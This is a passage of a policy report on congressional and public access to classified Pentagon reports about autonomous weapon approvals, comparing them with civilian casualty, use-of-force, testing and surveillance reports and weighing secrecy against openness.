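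Similar rules cover programmes under "alternative compensatory control measures", another form of extra protection. Under the text on GovInfo, details that the Secretary withholds go to the same committee leaders. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the other provisions let the Secretary start a programme without the usual 30-day wait if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm, as long as the committees are told within ten days. They also bar the Secretary from cutting off the committees' access to certain classified programmes and information. That should stop the department from punishing a committee that asks difficult questions, but it does not help members who never knew about a programme.

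### What a reader can do with the information

The most direct step is to question officials in private. The House Armed Services Committee can vote to close a hearing on the grounds that open testimony would endanger national security. It must hold that vote in public with a majority of its members present, which means at least 29 of the 57 on its published roster. After that, two members are enough to take testimony.

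A member can also bring one cleared personal aide to a closed hearing, with the chair's approval. The committee's rules do not extend this to closed briefings, which are less formal. If the Under Secretary for Policy briefed the committee on the annex instead of testifying at a hearing, members might not be able to bring their own aides.

If officials withhold documents, such as those explaining why approval was refused or a waiver granted, the committee can vote to issue a subpoena, but enforcing it requires the approval of the full House. The majority party therefore controls the strongest tool for getting more information, and a minority member worried by the annex would need support from members of the majority.

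Members can also use what they have read to write legislation. If the annexes showed several waivers still in effect years after the emergency had ended, the committees could propose that all waivers expire after 12 months, without identifying the weapons that prompted the change. The appropriations committees could withhold money for a weapon or make the money conditional on a full senior review.

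This is an advantage of giving secret information to legislators, but it makes the results hard for voters to judge. People outside Congress would see a new rule on waivers without knowing whether it fixed a serious problem. If nothing changed, they could not tell whether the committees were satisfied with the annex or had not read it.

### What members can say in public

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. A senator who read from the annex during a debate could not be prosecuted for the speech.

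The leading case also involved secret Pentagon documents. In June 1971 Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, called a night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers (a classified history of the Vietnam War) and put the whole study in the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print it. A grand jury investigating the leak summoned one of Gravel's aides.

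In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel's conduct at the meeting and gave an aide helping with legislative work the same protection as the senator. But it decided by five votes to four that the clause did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not an essential part of the Senate's work. Today, the clause would probably protect a senator who read the annex into a committee's record, but probably not one who emailed the same pages to a reporter.

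Even when the Speech or Debate Clause protects a member from prosecution, the member's own chamber can still impose discipline, because the clause only prevents questioning "in any other Place." In the House, disclosing the annex without authority would break the secrecy oath. Under Senate Rule XXIX, a senator who discloses the Senate's confidential business, including that of its committees, can face expulsion. Expulsion takes a two-thirds vote, so it is unlikely if the disclosure is popular, but a member could also lose a committee seat or the trust of colleagues who control access to other secrets.

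Staff run greater risks. Senate staff must sign a nondisclosure agreement to get a clearance, and penalties for breaking the rules include losing the clearance or the job. If the Senate's security office decides a violation was intentional, it can refer the case to the Justice Department. An aide who acted alone and passed on the annex outside any legislative work could not count on the protection the Supreme Court gave Gravel's aide.

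A committee can also choose to use classified material publicly. The House Armed Services Committee requires a majority of its members to be present for a vote authorising the use of material from closed sessions, and it treats all classified information as if it had been received in a closed session. If the Pentagon objected, such a vote would be a serious confrontation. The committee would more likely ask officials to declassify a few facts or agree on an unclassified summary.

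Without such a vote, members can still discuss anything unclassified, probably including whether the report had an annex, and they could give a general opinion of it. But opinions without evidence are hard to use, as a closed briefing in September 2026 showed.

### The September 2026 briefing

The previous year's defence authorization act required the Pentagon to give the Senate Armed Services Committee a classified briefing by 15 September on how it was carrying out the National Defense Strategy, its main statement of military priorities. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, gave the briefing. He is also an approver in senior review, so the committee might well question him about a section 1066 report.

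Afterwards senators gave reporters very different accounts, in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

| Senator | Party | View of the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Jacky Rosen | Democrat | Colby "was not forthcoming" |
| Mark Kelly | Democrat | Left with more questions than before |
| Kevin Cramer | Republican | "Just sort of dodge and punt" |
| Mike Rounds | Republican | "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report" |
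| Jim Banks | Republican | "Constructive, substantive"; it answered all his questions |
| Roger Wicker, the chair | Republican | Declined to comment on a classified session |

The critics came from both parties, so partisanship alone does not explain the criticism. The accounts may not contradict each other. Cramer was annoyed that Colby had arrived without a prepared statement for a briefing that Congress had required, while Banks may have come with a few specific questions and received good answers. The public cannot choose between these explanations without knowing what the senators asked and what Colby told them, and most of that was secret.

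The senators did reveal some of the discussion. Cramer said that Colby never answered yes or no when asked whether he had discussed sending the National Guard to provide security on Election Day. The story also reported that Colby had heard about such discussions but was not leading them. Senators have some freedom to describe a closed meeting because not everything said there is secret, but they have much less freedom to reveal classified facts, such as the contents of an annex.

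If the committee read a section 1066 annex, one senator might publicly call the list of waivers alarming and another might call it reassuring, and the public could not check either claim. The committee itself would be better informed than it was after Colby's briefing, because a briefing leaves members with only their memories and whatever notes they were allowed to take. With a written annex, members who disagreed could reread the same text, and the next year's members could compare it with the new annex.

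Officials may often be franker in private, which is the usual justification for classified reporting. But in the case Rounds complained about, several senators with a legal right to the information came away thinking they had not received it. A classified annex could be just as unhelpful if it contained little more than the public part.

### Does the public get the unclassified part?

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) noted that a law requiring a report may also specify whether the public can see it. Section 1066 does not specify this, so the public has to rely on more general laws or on somebody choosing to release the report.

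| Route | Does it cover a section 1066 report? |
|---|---|
| Posting on a Pentagon website | Probably, but not if the report contains classified or other exempt information |
| Pentagon's twice-yearly list of reports | Probably, but the list gives no contents |
| Government Publishing Office website | No |
| Congressional Record | Probably not |
| Freedom of information request | Yes, except for exempt passages |
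| Release by a committee or member | Yes, for the unclassified part, but nobody has to do it |

Section 122a, also in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, is the most promising. It requires the Secretary of Defense, "to the maximum extent practicable", to post online every report the department must by law submit to Congress. But the requirement does not cover a report that "contains" classified information, proprietary information or anything exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. It also does not cover information that the Secretary decides to withhold from the public for national security.

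These exceptions apply to whole reports, not just to the sensitive passages. Since section 1066 treats the annex as part of the report, a report with a one-page classified annex arguably "contains" classified information. The department could then decline to post the unclassified part, including a harmless list of names. One could also argue that the annex is a separate document and that the department should post everything else. That reading fits the law's purpose better, but the exception's wording favours the department.

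If the first report had no annex and no other exempt information, the department should have posted it. The lack of a public copy therefore suggests that the report had an annex or other restricted content, that it never arrived, or that the department did not follow section 122a. The last possibility is hard to prove because the law requires posting only as far as practicable.

Section 122a also requires the department to publish a list, by 1 January and 1 July each year, of all the reports it submitted to Congress under a statute in the previous six months, with each report's title, delivery date and legal basis. This list could settle whether the first report arrived. The requirement does not include the exceptions for classified and other sensitive information, so even a mostly secret report should appear. It was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026.

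A section 1066 report delivered on the deadline, 31 December 2025, should have appeared in the list due the next day or, if it just missed that, in the July list. A report delivered in the spring should also be in the July list. If the department has kept these lists up to date, they are the easiest place for an outsider to check. A report's absence from them would not quite prove that it was never delivered, because section 122a refers to reports submitted "to Congress" and an official might argue that a report to four committees does not count. That reading would exclude a great many defence reports and seems unlikely to be what Congress meant.

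The department could argue that it does not have to post or list waiver notifications, because section 130g calls them notifications, not reports. If it did list them, readers could count the waivers the Deputy Secretary had granted from the delivery dates alone, provided that each notification covered one waiver.

### Why the central website leaves it out

A newer law, the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of December 2022, created a single public website for reports to Congress. Young and Halpern (2023) explained in *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance* that agencies must send each covered report to the Government Publishing Office between 30 and 60 days after submitting it to Congress. The office then puts it online.

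The Act does not cover section 1066 reports. The "national security exception" in *44 U.S.C. § 7242* excludes any report that a law requires an agency to submit to the Armed Services or Appropriations Committees. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2024) tells agencies not to submit such reports to the website.

The exception depends on who receives a report, regardless of whether its contents are sensitive. It would exclude a report to the House Armed Services Committee on child care at military bases as well as one on autonomous weapons. Congress did not need such a broad exception to protect secrets, because the Act separately lets agencies withhold classified information and anything exempt from freedom of information requests (U.S. Code, *Title 44*).

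The exclusion has two less obvious effects. First, nobody has to write a letter to keep a section 1066 report off the website. When the Act applies, a committee chair who wants to keep a report off the website must send a letter, which the Government Publishing Office publishes, so readers at least learn that the chair withheld something. Second, the Act guarantees the top party leaders in both chambers access to every report it covers, but apparently not to reports it excludes. The leaders could probably still get the section 1066 report by asking the committees.

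The Congressional Record, the official account of Congress's proceedings, is not much help either. It lists reports that agencies submit to the House or Senate, but Young and Halpern note that it omits those sent directly to committees. Its entries usually give only a general description of a report's subject, according to the Law Library of Congress (2024).

### Requests and restrictive markings

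A member of the public can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The request must go to the Pentagon, because the Act does not apply to Congress. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond, though they often take much longer. If the request is refused, the requester can appeal and then sue.

One advantage of this route over section 122a is that the department must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a classified annex does not justify withholding the unclassified report. A requester could therefore obtain a document that the department had no duty to post. The department might still black out names or dates, but it would have to connect each deletion to one of the Act's exemptions.

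The department could try to classify information after receiving the request, but only information it had not already released. The executive order allows this only document by document, and only if the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or a designated senior official takes part in or directs the decision. This makes it harder for a junior official to hide an embarrassing entry.

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. That refusal would be hard to justify for the annual report, which a public law requires. It would be easier to justify for a waiver notification, because confirming that one existed would reveal that the Deputy Secretary had granted a waiver.

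A requester can ask the department to review the annex for declassification and appeal a refusal to the same interagency panel that handles classification challenges. This might eventually produce some of the text but is unlikely to help anyone trying to follow current weapons.

A more ordinary obstacle is the label "controlled unclassified information", which agencies use for unclassified information they want to keep from general circulation. Under House security rules, such markings are not classifications, but marked material may still be unsuitable for public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the department marked every page of the unclassified report this way, it would still satisfy section 1066, but cautious committee staff would probably not share the report.

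To withhold a marked page from a Freedom of Information Act request, the department would still need one of the Act's exemptions, because the marking alone is not one. The department has more freedom under section 122a, since the Secretary can decide to keep the information off the Pentagon's website in the interest of national security.

Committee members could avoid most of these difficulties by releasing the unclassified part themselves. The House oath covers only classified information, so a representative would not break the oath by posting a marked but unclassified report. However, the department could respond by moving more of the next report into the annex.

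## How have similar reports to legislatures worked?

Other reports to Congress with public and secret parts have sometimes given outsiders a lot of information. The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties is probably the best of them, because Congress specified what the public part must contain and independent groups can check individual entries. But it has often been late, and its latest totals are well below independent counts. Section 1066 also allows a classified annex, but it does not require the report to be published, and few people outside the government could check the report's lists.

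### The annual report on civilian casualties

Section 1057 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2018 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defence committees by 1 May each year on civilians harmed by US military operations in the previous year. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2024), which covers 2022, reprints the law. For each operation known or reasonably suspected to have harmed civilians, the department must give the date, place, type of operation, authority for each strike, and numbers of civilians and enemy fighters killed and injured. It must also explain why its figures differ from those of outside organisations, and update earlier reports when it learns more.

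The clause on the report's form is much stricter than the one in section 1066, which has none of the following requirements. The unclassified part must respond to every item on the list, and the department must publish it when it goes to Congress. The Secretary can withhold it only by certifying in writing that publication would threaten national security.

Congress added some of these requirements after the first report on civilian casualties, which covered operations in 2017, drew criticism. In *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018), Human Rights First objected that the report gave "only lump totals" and that the department had not yet assessed 450 allegations. The next year's act required an entry for each strike, according to the *Reference Guide*, a history of such laws by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). By the time the Department of Defense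 (2019) reported on operations in 2018, the law required publication. A later act required the department to disclose whether it had interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which covers 2025, shows what these additions achieved. It attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen and gives the date and place of each. It states that the units involved did not interview witnesses or visit any of the sites because the areas were contested. The department decided against condolence payments in all three cases.

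The entries are detailed enough for a reader to catch a mistake. The report's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada on 28 April, but the paragraph below it reverses the two numbers. Judging by the department's own arithmetic, the table must be correct, because the total of 153 deaths adds up only if 68 people died at Saada.

The law has not made all the information public. In the report on 2022, the department put enemy casualties from earlier strikes in a classified annex, although the law lists them among the items the unclassified part must address. The tables for 2025 also have no column for enemy casualties. The Yemen table has no breakdown into men, women and children, which CIVIC's guide lists among the requirements added in 2022. That may not be a breach, since the text of the law that the department reprinted in 2024 doesn't mention such a breakdown.

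### How the official count compares with independent ones

All the civilian deaths that the department attributed to its operations in 2025 occurred in Operation Rough Rider, the US bombing campaign against Yemen's Houthis between 15 March and 6 May. Three independent groups also counted deaths in the campaign. The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 civilians killed in 339 US strikes, and The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) gives the project's injury count as 467. Airwars, a British monitoring group, documented at least 224 deaths, according to Middle East Eye (2025). Mwatana for Human Rights, the Yemeni organisation that wrote Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), counted the fewest.

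| Source of the count | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Deaths compared with the official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 | – |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 | 36% higher |
| Airwars | At least 224 | – | At least 46% higher |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 | At least 56% higher |

Unfinished assessments could explain much of the gap. The department was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen on 1 February 2026, the cut-off for its figures. If those incidents killed an average of between three and four civilians each, the official total would match Mwatana's. An average of nearly six would match the Yemen Data Project's.

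The investigators also had different evidence. Mwatana's team visited several strike sites and carried out 59 interviews for a study that also covered the previous US campaign. The department had intelligence and imagery that Mwatana lacked, but it had nobody on the ground. The department warns in its report that information from outside organisations can be incomplete or inaccurate when used alone. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the department's own information.

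The disagreement over boat strikes is different, because it is mainly about whether the dead were civilians. Since September 2025, US forces have been attacking vessels in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration accuses of carrying drugs. The Intercept put the number killed in 2025 at more than 120. The department found no civilian casualties in the area covered by Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls the strikes extrajudicial executions, while the administration calls the targets "narcoterrorists".

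Better counting would not settle that argument, because the department leaves out anyone it considers to have given up civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. Its count of zero therefore depends heavily on whom it puts in that group. A section 1066 report could have the same problem, since the department also decides which weapons belong on the lists.

Entries for individual incidents allow outsiders to correct the record, although it can take years. The report for 2025 adds a teenage boy to the deaths from an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. The military had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child there. Civil society organisations sent in new information, and Africa Command, which runs US operations on most of the continent, re-examined the footage and interviewed more people. The same report adds eight deaths from a ground operation in Iraq in January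 2018. A yearly total would be much harder to challenge, because outsiders could not tell which deaths it already included.

### Late, but public within days

The casualty report has a fixed deadline of 1 May, so it is easy to tell how late each edition is. CIVIC (2020) praised the department for delivering one edition with "minimal delay" in the first months of the pandemic, but others have been much later.

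| Year covered | Due | Published or delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 May 2018 | About the start of June 2018 | About a month |
| 2019 | 1 May 2020 | 6 May 2020 | Five days |
| 2022 | 1 May 2023 | 2024 | At least eight months |
| 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 10 or 11 August 2026 | More than three months |

Accounts of when Congress received the latest civilian casualty report conflict. Human Rights Watch says it was delivered on 10 August, while two officials told The Intercept it was delivered on the 11th. A Pentagon official told The Intercept that the department would submit the report "in the coming months". But the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Jack Reed, linked to a copy the week it arrived, and the department has posted the report on its website.

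The publication duty seems to have worked, if untidily. Although an official would not confirm that the report existed, Reed had no reason to hesitate before sharing it, because the law required the department to publish it. Nobody on the defence committees has shared a section 1066 report, and a cautious member might hesitate to release one without a similar publication requirement.

The duty to report on casualties is less clearly secure. The law, as the department reprinted it in 2024, was due to expire in December 2024, seven years after its enactment. Congress had already extended that term from five years. The department still described the report for 2025 as required by section 1057 "as amended", so Congress has probably extended the law again.

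A bigger worry is that the department may no longer have the staff to do the work. Central Command, which is responsible for operations in Yemen and Iran, has cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) credited the department with progress on a 2022 plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, but according to The Intercept, the inspector general also described civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive".

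The next report should be a much harder test, because it will cover the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions and that there was one active civilian casualty investigation. If the department lacks the staff to investigate other possible cases, it could meet every requirement for the report's form and still give a civilian casualty figure that is far too low.

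### The report on rules for using force

Section 1264 of the same act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, requires the President to report to eight congressional committees by 1 March each year on changes to the legal and policy frameworks for military force and related operations. The President must also list the groups and individuals that the United States could lawfully attack under the authorization Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For each, the President must explain the legal and factual basis and state whether US forces have used force.

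Congress separated public from classified material more carefully here than in section 1066. The public part must include every change to the frameworks and the reasons for it, and the President must publish that part when the committees receive it. The law doesn't expressly require the list of groups to be in the public part, so the President can put at least some of it in a classified annex.

The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), posted in February, discloses that on 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded a 2022 Biden memorandum and restored his first-term rules for "direct action" against terrorist targets. The public can find out less about the overdue rewrite of the Directive.

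The annexes are harder to interpret. The first *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* submitted under section 1264, in 2018, updated a document that the Obama administration had published in December 2016. It states that any topic missing from both the update and its classified annex "remains unchanged". Someone with access to both can rely on that, but a public reader who finds nothing new on a topic can't tell whether the policy is unchanged or the change is in the annex. A partly public approval register would have the same flaw. Congress later reduced the problem in the reports by requiring every change to appear in the public part.

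These reports have usually been more punctual than the ones on casualties. One large exception was the 2020 edition, which President Trump submitted on 16 October, seven and a half months late, according to the White House's *Unclassified Annex* (2021). President Biden sent the next two presidential letters on the deadline, each with an unclassified report and a classified annex (Biden 2022, *Letter to Certain Congressional Committees on the Annual Report*; Biden 2023). The 2026 edition was early.

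The difference probably has a lot to do with the work involved. A government should already know when it has changed its own rules, but it may have to investigate a strike for months to learn who died. Section 1066 is much closer to the report on rules, because the approvals, waivers and refusals are the department's own decisions. A handful of senior officials make them, and the Directive already requires paperwork for them, so the department could not easily blame a long delay on the difficulty of finding out what those officials had decided.

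Section 1264 also requires notice of each change within 30 days. This resembles the briefing duty for changes to the Directive, except that the notice must be written and unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The law's publication clause covers only the annual reports, but the White House has published at least one notice. That 2021 notice, titled "unclassified annex", disclosed that President Biden had set interim guidance on the use of force on 20 January, his first day in office.

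### Test results and surveillance statistics

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who assesses whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, also reports to Congress each year. If the report is classified, the law requires an unclassified version as well. With the fiscal 2021 report, the office began producing a third version, marked as controlled unclassified information, which contains material left out of the public one.

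This precedent should most concern anyone hoping to read a section 1066 report. Officials did not have to show that the missing material met the standard for classification. The public edition still has separate entries for individual weapons, which helps a little because readers can notice when an aircraft's entry is much less detailed than it was the year before. They could not detect the same omission in a report made up of totals.

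Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the tester's office in May 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The office has a representative on the working group that advises the officials who approve weapons in senior review, so the cuts could weaken both the evidence behind the approvals and the public reporting of it.

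The intelligence agencies take the opposite approach and publish totals without describing individual cases. Under a 2015 law, the Director of National Intelligence must release yearly statistics on surveillance, such as the number of court orders and the estimated number of targets. Outsiders can follow trends and ask about sudden jumps, but they can't look up a target or check whether a particular order was justified.

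These reports also depend on agencies to explain their counting methods. In the year to November 2022, the FBI's searches for information about Americans in one large surveillance database totaled 204,090 under the old counting method and 119,383 under a new one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published both figures, which showed that the new method alone lowered the count by about two-fifths. Publishing only the second figure would have exaggerated the fall from the previous year.

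If the Pentagon published only counts of its weapons decisions, it would need to add a similar note whenever it changed which approvals it counted.

### Why Pentagon reports are often late

Congress required just over 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and more than 1,400 in 2020, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, a June 2026 article. Elizabeth Field, then a senior official at the office, said in 2023 that Pentagon staff had to go through each year's act "almost line by line" to find new requirements. Finding them and assigning each to the right team could take three to six months.

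That delay should not have made the first section 1066 report late. The act became law in December 2024, so even after six months of sorting, the responsible office would have had about half a year to compile four lists. But if the process took as long as usual, the office may not have known about the last-minute additions on legal review. The department will have no good excuse for errors in the second report, which is due on 31 December 2026.

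Slow sorting can't explain all late reports. The department missed the 2026 deadline for the casualty report by more than three months, even though it had been producing the report for years and the contents were mostly familiar.

Congress has tried to speed up compliance by withholding money. According to CIVIC, the fiscal 2022 act held back a quarter of certain operating funds for the Secretary's office until the department released its policy on civilian harm, which a 2018 law had required. The department issued its instruction on civilian harm in December 2023, two years after Congress imposed the penalty. It published an action plan in the meantime, so the penalty may have had some effect, but it did not produce the policy quickly.

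### Reports drafted by AI

Some officials think AI can help with the backlog, and the June 2026 article cites public remarks by two of them. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 12 June, Emil Michael described loading the relevant papers into an AI system and having it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Michael is also an approver in senior review, so a section 1066 report could cover some of his own decisions.

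The other is Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary who spoke at a technology conference on 23 April. Glassman had told a short-staffed team with a report due to "use GenAI.mil", the department's AI platform, and "do the best you can". A week later the team called the result the best report it had written in five years. DefenseScoop reported that Glassman did not identify the report.

This is decent evidence that at least one team has used AI to draft a report for Congress, but much weaker evidence about quality, since the praise came from the people who submitted the work. Michael's figures of 200 hours and five hours sound more like illustrations than measurements. Neither official mentioned section 1066, and there is no public sign that AI wrote any part of that report.

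A good AI system drafting a report could probably compare this year's lists with last year's and point out any weapon that had disappeared, which an overworked official might miss. The risk is that nobody checks the draft against the records. It is unclear how the Pentagon reviews such drafts for accuracy. The June article mentions a report on business AI that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew after researchers found invented claims in its case studies.

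Outsiders caught KPMG's errors because they could look up the companies involved. If a draft section 1066 report merged two drones with similar names or left out a refusal, hardly anyone would be able to notice. The committees could reasonably ask that an official certify that someone has compared each list with the signed decisions, whether a person or software wrote the first draft.

Drafting may also be a small part of the job. The cover of the casualty report for 2025 lists a cost of only about $2,450, nearly all of it labour. That figure may be unreliable, because the estimate is dated 4 April 2025, two days before the first of the three strikes the report describes. Still, the expensive part of a report like this is investigating the strikes, and drafting software cannot replace work such as interviewing witnesses.

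### The United Kingdom

No British law requires ministers to give Parliament a list of the autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted. Parliament has to rely on questions, committee inquiries and whatever the Ministry of Defence chooses to publish.

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The report asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to give Parliament enough information to examine its policy properly. The committee accepted that some of this information would be sensitive, but argued that Parliament had established ways of handling such material and that secrecy should not be used to avoid accountability.

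In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition, partly because a narrow one could soon be out of date, and repeated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. That assurance is hard to test without a definition. The Royal Navy uses the Phalanx gun, which counts as an autonomous weapon under the US Directive, so the British government must mean something narrower by "fully autonomous".

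Legal reviews of new weapons have a firmer basis in Britain than in the United States. Britain, unlike the United States, is a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. But the article doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and the Ministry of Defence doesn't publish its own, so outsiders can't tell how many there have been or which weapons failed.

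The main later change to the ministry's internal rules came in November 2024, when it published a directive on "dependable" AI that sets out who is responsible for managing the risks of military AI systems. The directive gives Parliament a better idea of how decisions should be made, but it created no duty to report the decisions themselves. In this respect Britain resembles the United States before section 1066, when the policy was public but the decisions made under it were not. The American public may not have learned much more so far, but the defence committees now have a legal right to the lists.

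### Which features go with useful disclosure?

| Report | Fixed public contents | Named items | Outside check | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Yes | Each strike | Strong | Yes |
| Rules for using force | Yes, for changes | Each change; groups may be secret | Limited | Yes |
| Weapons tests | Partly | Individual weapons | Limited | Unclassified version must go to Congress |
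| Surveillance statistics | Yes, as numbers | No | Limited | Yes |
| Section 1066 | No; all four lists can go in the annex | Not necessarily in public | Very weak | None of its own |

The best evidence is the change in the casualty report, because the department, the subject and most of the law stayed the same. In 2018 the department published totals. Once the law required details of each operation, the department published dates, places and numbers for individual strikes. The first report was public even though the publication duty seems to have come later, which suggests the required contents mattered more than the duty to publish. But the two requirements came close together, and public criticism may have pushed the department in the same direction.

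Naming items seems to matter because the other features depend on it. Independent groups can investigate a strike at Ras Isa port on 17 April, and they could ask about a named drone, but they can do little with a count of three unnamed items. The surveillance statistics are useful without names mainly because they cover several years and the numbers are large enough to show a meaningful trend. Approvals of autonomous weapons are likely to be too few for that.

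An outside check would be the hardest feature to copy. Air strikes leave witnesses, wreckage and video, and Mwatana's investigators could interview survivors without the Pentagon's permission. But a senior review happens in an office, and most of the people who know the result have security clearances. The nearest substitute would be for an auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office or the inspector general, to compare the lists with the department's files.

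Four cases can't show how much each feature contributes. Three of the reports have both a clear publication duty and fixed public contents, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. The sample is also biased toward success, because all four reports have public editions, and reports that went only to the committees are much harder to study. A department may also disclose more about casualties than about weapons simply because the Houthis and the world's press already know where the bombs fell.

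Section 1066 still seems likely to improve most if Congress specified what the reports must make public. If Congress added only a duty to publish, the department could comply by posting a cover page.

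## How much could be published without harming security?

Publishing yearly counts, the number of waivers and the names of weapons that are already public would probably carry little risk. The department has better reasons to withhold detailed test results, the conditions on an approval and the places where troops use a weapon. The cases in between are harder, but delaying publication or giving less detail would often remove most of the danger.

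### The case for secrecy

Even a one-line entry can help an enemy. Suppose a report listed a sea drone as approved for fielding on 12 June 2028. A rival navy would learn that the drone can pick its own targets, so jamming its radio link might not stop an attack. It would also learn that the drone could reach units within months. A reported refusal would help the rival too, because it could stop spending on defences against that drone, at least for a while.

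Weaknesses are more dangerous to reveal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that an enemy who can predict how an autonomous weapon behaves can manipulate it. The group describes researchers who made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting tape on the sign in a particular pattern. If a published test summary disclosed that a drone ignored tanks towing trailers, enemy crews would tow trailers to avoid attack.

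The conditions on an approval can also reveal a weakness. According to the same group, Project Maven's image-recognition software was first trained on images of Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until it was trained on satellite images of that country. If the department disclosed that it had approved a drone only for deserts, an enemy would know to fight it in a forest.

Facts that are harmless one at a time may be revealing together. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory, and Just Security quotes an explanation of it by David Pozen, a legal scholar who wrote a 2005 article on the theory. For example, the department might disclose on 1 March that it has granted a waiver for an unnamed weapon, then announce a rush order of batteries for a particular drone on 10 March. In April, a local newspaper might report that a drone unit is leaving for the Gulf. Someone who read all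 three could make a good guess at which weapon had skipped senior review and where it was going. AI makes such guesses easier, because software can search years of contracts and press reports in minutes.

Publicity could also make the review worse. An official who expected a refusal memo to appear in a newspaper might write it more vaguely, or telephone the programme manager instead. Approvers might hesitate to refuse a weapon from a well-connected manufacturer, or to approve a useful one that would look alarming in a headline.

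Manufacturers also have secrets, such as their training data and software designs. A small drone company might lose its other customers after a public refusal, even if its engineers could fix the fault in a month. Section 130 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2021) already authorizes the department to withhold certain technical data from the public.

### The case for openness and the double black box

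If the department publishes nothing, the public depends on a few people to check its decisions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that congressional committees, courts and leakers provide only limited checks on the misuse of secrecy.

Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, is about what happens when secretive institutions start to use AI. The outer box is official secrecy, which prevents outsiders from seeing what an agency does. The inner box is the AI itself, because even the engineers who built it often cannot trace how it reached a result. In a short Just Security essay with the same title and argument, Deeks writes that "thin staffing, limited expertise, and politics" make it harder for Congress to oversee secret decisions. AI makes it even harder to establish whether such a decision was lawful and sensible, who was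 responsible for it and what justified it.

The metaphor fits autonomous weapons well. A committee member may be able to read that officials approved a drone, but those officials may not be able to explain why it attacked one vehicle and not another. In a review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) points out that legislators will not necessarily know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether autonomy contributed to civilian deaths. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate.

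Publishing the approval lists would reduce some of the government secrecy around these weapons, but it would not explain how their AI makes choices. When nobody can explain a weapon's choices, the best substitute is evidence of how it behaves, mostly test results, but these are also what an enemy would most like to have. This conflict is worse for AI weapons than for older ones, and changing the format of the lists would not remove it.

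Outside experts could catch mistakes that a small cleared group had missed. In the Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values*, Deeks argues that secrecy can lower the quality of a policy by reducing how many people work on it, and can later help officials hide their errors. The excerpt also cites interviews by the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, in which numerous officials freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The commission finished its work in 2021, so officials may know more now.

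In *The Double Black Box*, a Lawfare podcast (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks described an experiment that shows what experts might look for. Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would detect speeding in real driving data. They told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent, and gave a third a detailed specification. The three groups issued very different numbers of tickets because they had made different choices about questions such as whether two bursts of speeding within a few miles were one offence or two.

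The law of war is much less precise than a speed limit, so engineers who build a weapon to comply with it probably make many more choices of this kind. Outsiders could question those choices if they knew about them. A list of names and dates would not reveal the choices, but it would at least show outsiders which weapons to ask about.

Voters need some detail about autonomous weapons, though less than engineers do. Schulhofer argues in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that citizens cannot meaningfully take part in making or overseeing policy without relevant information. A voter who objects to autonomous weapons that target people cannot currently find out whether the government has approved one. Patel writes that the book describes two cases in which public pushback led agencies to change their plans for AI, which is some evidence that public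 opinion can make a difference.

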